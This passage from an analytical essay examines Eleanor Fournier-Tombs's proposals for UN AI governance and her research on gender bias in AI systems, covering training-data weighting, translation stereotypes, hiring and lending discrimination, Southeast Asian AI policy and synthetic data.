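Taken as a general rule, however, the remark conflicts with the 2023 note, which based its case for UN leadership on harms that cross borders. Someone who has never used AI can be fooled by a cloned voice, and the caller may be abroad. The note also warned about disinformation in places such as Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where social media companies had invested relatively little in moderation, and that danger depends little on how widely people there use AI.

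Commenting on the panel's findings on a United Nations page, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that where institutions, skills and data are lacking, AI can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that nobody designed with them in mind. A country assessment should therefore measure exposure to other countries' AI separately from the country's own use of AI. Measuring only adoption would give some of the least protected countries low scores, wrongly suggesting that they face little risk.

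### Could existing institutions do the job?

Ryan Nabil, a technology policy researcher at a think tank in Washington, opposes a global AI agency that lacks a specific mandate. He argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development pose different problems and need different institutions. He wants existing UN agencies to handle AI in their own fields, mostly through voluntary frameworks and starting with non-military uses.

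He particularly doubts the comparison with nuclear power. Inspectors can monitor reactors and nuclear material, but AI depends heavily on data, algorithms and knowledge that spread easily. Private companies also develop much of it. Governments broadly agree that nuclear proliferation is dangerous, but they have no such agreement about AI's long-term risks. Even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 drew five votes against, including India's and Russia's, and eight abstentions, including China's.

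His argument about barriers to entry works better for using AI than for building the most powerful models. The UN report found that only a handful of organizations have the computing power to train those models, and a few countries control critical inputs for AI chips. Inspectors could monitor large computing centers, though not everyone who runs a smaller model.

Fournier-Tombs could accept much of what Nabil says without contradicting her own writings. The 2023 note did not require a new agency, and its proposals for coordinating UN bodies would let each keep its own field. Her co-author Ndior, however, had worried about excessive specialization in AI. In *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture* (2023), Ndior supported a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitization, an idea from the Effective Multilateralism Board. The commission would also cover data and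 the internet, so it would probably trouble Nabil more than an AI agency would, since he objects to broad mandates.

The main disagreement is over binding rules. Nabil thinks voluntary agreements have a better chance, while Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors wanted a convention. So far, governments have behaved as he expected, and she comes close to conceding this in her "light-touch" remark. That doesn't mean voluntary rules are enough. She had already objected to voluntary guidance for the UN's own AI because nobody could enforce it, and voluntary rules for companies and states have the same problem.

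### Should the UN assess advanced AI?

In a paper that came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and an Oxford research group, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues do not object to UN involvement but doubt that one process can do everything. They propose that the UN produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists would write a separate report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, hosted by another body such as the OECD or the International Science Council.

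Their reasoning shows a problem with the faster version of the IPCC in the 2023 note. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which commits governments to the findings but is also a large part of why the process takes so long. A yearly report couldn't easily get the same commitment. Pouget and colleagues add that a UN team covering every AI issue would have less time for advanced systems, and that political negotiations over one report could compromise the independence of the other. They also thought the UN lacked a secretariat with the technical knowledge of the UK's AI Safety Institute, which supported an earlier international report led by Bengio.

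Governments chose a different arrangement from the one Pouget and colleagues recommended. The UN's panel reports every year, covers a wide range of subjects and has full control over its text. This makes it faster and more independent, but it lacks the commitment that comes from governments approving each line. As co-chair, Bengio brings some expertise from the earlier report. Pouget and colleagues acknowledged that if the world could have only one process, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

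Fournier-Tombs has not argued against a separate report on advanced AI, and her proposals leave room for one. She was willing to let outside observatories do country assessments for the panel, and specialists could supply evidence on advanced models in the same way. Her main condition would presumably be the one she set for the panel, that each year's results be comparable with the previous year's. This is particularly difficult for advanced AI because a test that challenges one year's models may be too easy for the next year's.

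## What does she say about gender, and about who gets a say in AI?

In their architecture note, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues noted a feminist objection to the EU's draft law, which allowed "high-risk" uses under conditions but banned those with unacceptable risk. The critics argued that a use that is high-risk for most people may pose an unacceptable risk to a marginalized group. Suppose a border control system wrongly stops 1% of travelers overall. It could be wrongly stopping 10.5% of a group that makes up a twentieth of travelers, and only 0.5% of everyone else. A regulator who checked only the average would miss this difference.

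Fournier-Tombs has mostly applied this concern to women.

### "Gender Reboot"

Fournier-Tombs's *Gender Reboot* (Springer, October 2023) covers work, self-image and safety, and education. According to the publisher's description on The Living Library, the book combines expert and personal interviews with her reflections on raising young children during the pandemic. It examines how gender norms show up in AI and how AI might serve equality.

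In *AI, Gender Roles, and the Future of Equality*, a July 2024 episode of the We Are PoWEr Podcast, she explained why she wrote the book. Early in the pandemic, she had a nine-month-old, a four-year-old and a consulting job with little security. She and her husband looked after the children by day and worked at night. It made her angry that she had so little time for her COVID-19 forecasts. She began thinking about how much care society expects from women, and then came across research on AI's bias against them.

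Much of her argument about gender doesn't depend on AI. Women can now apply for jobs that employers openly refused their mothers, at least in the West, but she thinks they won't be equal at work while they still do most of the care, so men need to be free to do it too. For the book, she spoke to men in caring jobs who had faced suspicion, including the only male midwife in Quebec, although the province has many male obstetricians. She worries about AI partly because a model that always writes about nurses as women and captains as men narrows the choices of both sexes.

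She is not against the technology and would like to see more women building it. She mentions chatbots for survivors of domestic violence and tools for women's health as things they might build.

### How a stereotype gets into a model and out again

In *Addressing (Un)intelligence* (United Nations University, 2022), Fournier-Tombs traced gender stereotypes in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, back to what people write. She cites a 2015 Wikimedia study that found that 90% of Wikipedia's contributors were men and that entries on female leaders and historical figures were less likely to be extensive. These stereotypes can also vary by country. Napp (2023) compared how strongly writing from more than 70 countries associates men with careers and math, and women with family and the arts.

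A developer then chooses which text to train on. Fournier-Tombs lists the sources of GPT-3's training text and their sizes in tokens (words or parts of words). The third column here is calculated from her figures.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 410 | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (web pages) | 19 | 4% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 2% | 8% |
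| Books2 | 55 | 11% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% |

Relative to its size, Wikipedia counted about seven times as much as Common Crawl in training. So OpenAI decided which text should count most, and a company that can make that decision can also take gender into account when making it.

During training, the model learns which words tend to occur together. Researchers can see this most easily in word embeddings, a simpler technique that gives each word a list of numbers, or vector, so that words from similar contexts have similar vectors. To test a word such as "impulsive", they can compare its vector with those for "he" and "she". A common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

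Vectors also produce analogies. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "programmer" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a new vector, and the word nearest to it completes the analogy. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues put one result in the title of a paper, "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?", and the first chapter of "Gender Reboot" has nearly the same title.

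Rathee, Banker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms propagate gender bias in the marketplace*, found that algorithms learn to associate women with more negative consumer traits than men, such as impulsive rather than planned investing. The Keller Center's *Algorithms are Propagating Bias*, apparently about the same research, describes a test of 59 traits, from "reasonable" to "unkind", using embeddings trained on Common Crawl, which is also the largest source in the table above.

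The stereotypes then appear in what the model writes. Fournier-Tombs reports that GPT-3 put more men than women in its short stories and associated the women with family, emotions and body parts rather than politics, sports or war.

She and Castets-Renard also tested machine translation in a 2021 study. They gave Google's and Microsoft's translation programs ten Chinese phrases in Pinyin, the Roman spelling of Chinese, in which "ta" can mean either "he" or "she". The results appear in *Gender-sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia* (Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Google used "he" for the philosopher, the captain and the programmer, and "she" for the secretary and the people doing laundry and minding a child. Microsoft translated only eight of the phrases and used "he" in all of them.

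A program can even exaggerate the bias in its data. If 60% of the philosophers in the training text are men, and the program always picks the more common pronoun, all of its philosophers will be men.

In the last step, the stereotypes return to society. On the podcast, Fournier-Tombs said that people start to internalize stereotypes when they see them constantly, so a woman who never sees female leaders may not imagine becoming one. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) provide some experimental support for this in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, which tested whether search results reflect a society's gender inequality and how those results affect the people who see them. The Swaddle, reporting on research into search algorithms and hiring, quotes the finding that people who see biased results think and act in ways that reinforce inequality. But an experiment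 of this kind shows an immediate effect, while Fournier-Tombs fears a slower loss of decades of progress.

The loop closes when the output becomes new training data. Fournier-Tombs notes that people had already used GPT-3 to write Wikipedia entries.

### Can developers fix it?

Her 2022 article compares AI with the subject of her doctoral work, collective intelligence, which is the knowledge a group produces by deliberating. Both go wrong if the contributors are too alike, or if there are so many that a new idea goes unnoticed. The comparison is limited, though, because one person with a good objection can change everybody's mind in a debate, while an uncommon view in training mostly counts for less, however good it is, unless the developer gives it extra weight.

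She suggests retraining models on smaller, unbiased datasets, choosing pronouns at random in translation, and assessing a tool's effects on gender before its release. Random pronouns would help with isolated phrases like the ones she tested, but would do little for a short story, where the problem is what the characters do.

Some feminists think such repairs are hopeless. One abstract in Trinity College Dublin's *Gender and AI Symposium Programme and Registration* calls large language models "inherently oppressive and patriarchal" because they replace lived experience with numerical abstractions. Fournier-Tombs's own translation test is a reasonable reply, at least on stereotypes. Two companies' programs translated the same phrases differently, so how much a system stereotypes depends partly on choices its makers can change.

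It is harder to say how much current systems stereotype. GPT-3 is several generations old, and the studies above examined embeddings and search engines, so they are better evidence for her account of the mechanism than for how today's chatbots behave. UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, has warned that AI is still reproducing old stereotypes and leaving women out of decisions, according to Carmo (2026), *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*. The agency also cited a Berkeley center that found gender bias in 44% of 133 AI systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026). That figure means little without knowing how the center chose the systems. If it chose ones that had already drawn complaints, the share among all AI systems could be far lower.

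### Discrimination in jobs and loans

Stereotypes do more direct harm when a program uses them to make decisions. Fournier-Tombs's main example is a tool Amazon built to screen job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had scrapped it. By her account, the tool rejected applicants whose CVs contained phrases such as "captain of the female rugby team" or the name of a women's college. Leaving gender off the application form would not have helped, because the program could infer it from other details.

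She wants auditors to test every such tool before anyone uses it, and compares AI to aviation, where nobody would fly if planes kept crashing. She made much the same case for approving the UN's own systems. For a CV screener, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that reveals gender, and check whether the scores change.

Loans are more difficult. Fournier-Tombs said on the podcast that lending algorithms rate men as better able to repay "with all other variables being equal", and she blamed historical data in which men earned more. Paired applications would reveal this. But suppose a bank lends everyone four times their income, so a man who earns $50,000 can borrow $200,000 and a woman who earns $40,000 can borrow $160,000. The bank passes the test, because a woman with the man's income would get the same loan, but the pay gap still affects who can buy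 a house. This doesn't meet Fournier-Tombs's definition of discrimination, which is a different output "based only on the gender". Requiring the bank to offset past inequality would take a different standard, and probably a law to set it.

### AI policy in four Southeast Asian countries

At UNU Macau, Fournier-Tombs led a team that studied AI and gender in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines between March and September 2022. Australia's foreign ministry funded the project. The researchers reviewed national policies, held workshops, and interviewed 23 people from government, business, universities and civil society. They sorted the risks to women into discrimination, stereotyping and exclusion. Exclusion covers women's small share of AI jobs.

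All four countries had an AI strategy or ethics guidelines. Most of these promised fairness but mentioned gender only in passing, if at all, and the team found no move toward assessing how new systems affect women. The Philippines' AI roadmap did not include gender, even though the country had a detailed plan for women's equality and ranked 19th in the world and first in Asia in the World Economic Forum's 2022 report on gender gaps.

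The research is better evidence about policy than about harm. Many interviewees knew only of pilot projects, and several of the team's examples of discrimination, including Amazon's, came from the United States. The team conducted 23 interviews across four countries, with the fewest in the Philippines, so it could not have estimated how often AI treated women in the region unfairly.

The team recommended that each country set up a committee or task force on AI's social effects, which would choose someone to lead assessments of high-risk uses. It also proposed guidelines on gender, shared technical standards for the region, and investment in women's training, networks, companies and participation in policymaking. The guidelines would be voluntary, although a year earlier Fournier-Tombs had dismissed voluntary guidance as inadequate for the UN. Countries whose AI was still at the pilot stage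 may have been unwilling to accept anything stricter.

Later research suggests that governments have been slow to respond. According to Global Government Forum's *Asian Development Bank calls on governments to harness AI for gender equality*, an Asian Development Bank study found that most national AI strategies in Asia and the Pacific still did not explicitly consider gender equality. UN Women and UNU Macau have since added insecurity as a fourth risk in UN Innovation Network's *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda in South-East Asia*.

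### Missing data

Nobody can check whether a lender treats women fairly if the records don't show who is a woman. The team found that many economic and security statistics in the Philippines weren't broken down by sex.

One possible remedy is synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records without containing anyone's personal information. *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (September 2023) considers what it could do for the Global South, where data are much scarcer. Fournier-Tombs wrote the paper with Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, and Serge Stinckwich, who was head of research at UNU Macau.

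If a clinic has records for 900 men and 100 women, a model trained on them will learn mostly about men. The clinic could generate records for 800 artificial women to even up the numbers, but they would all follow patterns found in the original 100. If those 100 women all lived in Manila, the artificial records would resemble theirs and add no information about women farmers.

The three authors acknowledge that synthetic data are not equivalent to real data, and warn that they can spread bias and increase a model's errors. RMIT Vietnam's *The hidden costs of using 'synthetic data' to train AI models* adds that a model that relies too heavily on synthetic data can "collapse", producing more and more false information. Fournier-Tombs also helped de Wilde, Arora and colleagues write *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*, published in February 2024, which gives guidelines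 for any system that uses some synthetic data.

Countries could also share real data. An October 2023 brief that UNU-CPR lists among her publications proposes a strategy for combining international discussions on cross-border data flows and on AI. Its title refers to "safe data sharing" for "inclusive" AI. Whether sharing is inclusive depends on the terms. It might give a small country enough records to train a useful health model, but the same records could go to a foreign company that sells the finished model back to that country.

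### Connected Women

The architecture note describes poor treatment of AI workers in the Global South, where leading companies hire vulnerable people at low pay to label the data that models learn from. It gives Connected Women, a women-run social enterprise in the Philippines, as a better example. Connected Women trains women in data annotation and helps them find remote work. The program has awarded 1,046 scholarships since 2020, and 20% of graduates found work immediately.

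These are the organization's own figures, and UNU-CPR thanked Connected Women's Gina Romero, among others, for attending the workshop or commenting on the note. About 209 women went straight into work if every scholarship holder graduated, and fewer if some dropped out.

The 20% figure doesn't show how many graduates got jobs because of the program. Women who apply for a scholarship are probably keener than average to find work, and some would have found it anyway. If 15% of similar women got jobs without the training, it helped about 5 in every 100 graduates. If 25% did, the training may have delayed graduates from finding work. The best comparison would be with applicants who just missed a scholarship, ideally because the organization chose recipients by lottery. It would also help to know how many graduates were working a year later, since a count of immediate jobs leaves out anyone who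 took a few months to find one.

Pay matters as much as the number of jobs. Data annotation is labeling, which the note describes as badly paid elsewhere, and the note gives no wages for the graduates. Hiring more women to label data also does not necessarily make a model fairer, because labelers usually follow the client's instructions. The note's suggestion to give such groups advisory roles is better, since an adviser can object to the instructions themselves.

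### Would a seat at the table change the outcome?

Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors wanted quotas for consultations on AI, to ensure diversity by location, age, race, gender, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, socioeconomic status and disability. No meeting could include every combination of these, since even two categories for each would produce 256. Organizers would have to meet each quota separately, and they could do so largely with educated professionals from capital cities unless they took socioeconomic status as seriously as the other characteristics.

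A bigger difficulty is that the people who fill the seats would have no vote, and the companies they want to influence are mostly in a few countries. They can offer information, which is sometimes enough. Fournier-Tombs gives the example of Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing app. Women had suffered kidnapping and sexual violence on rides they booked through it. After heavy criticism, the company let passengers share their location with family and friends and introduced better biometric checks on drivers. Biometrics worried her when aid agencies used them on refugees, but here the checks protect the more vulnerable person. She says the changes made a big difference but gives no figures for attacks before and after.

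Gojek had good reason to listen to Indonesian women because it needed them as customers. A company in California that earns almost nothing in Indonesia has much less reason to listen, regardless of who speaks at the consultation. Many countries are in Indonesia's position because the United States and China dominate AI computing.

Her answer is capacity building. The architecture note proposes that the UN help countries acquire hardware, software, connectivity and skills, and on the podcast she said those who control technology control society. Skills are the cheapest of these and would help even without the rest. A government with a few competent data scientists can test a foreign system before buying it and refuse one that fails. But those scientists could not train a model to compete with the leading ones without far more computing power, and the note does not specify who would pay for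 that.

Many women trained in technology in the Philippines also don't stay in the workforce, according to the Southeast Asia report. Women make up no more than 30% of graduates in engineering and technology. In 2015, about 73% of women with science and technology degrees were in the workforce, compared with 93% of men. These figures suggest that women are at most about a quarter of the technical workforce. Their participation falls after 25, when many marry, and again at 35, especially in computing. More scholarships won't keep women in the workforce if they still have to do most of the care at home, which is why Fournier-Tombs stresses that men should do their share.
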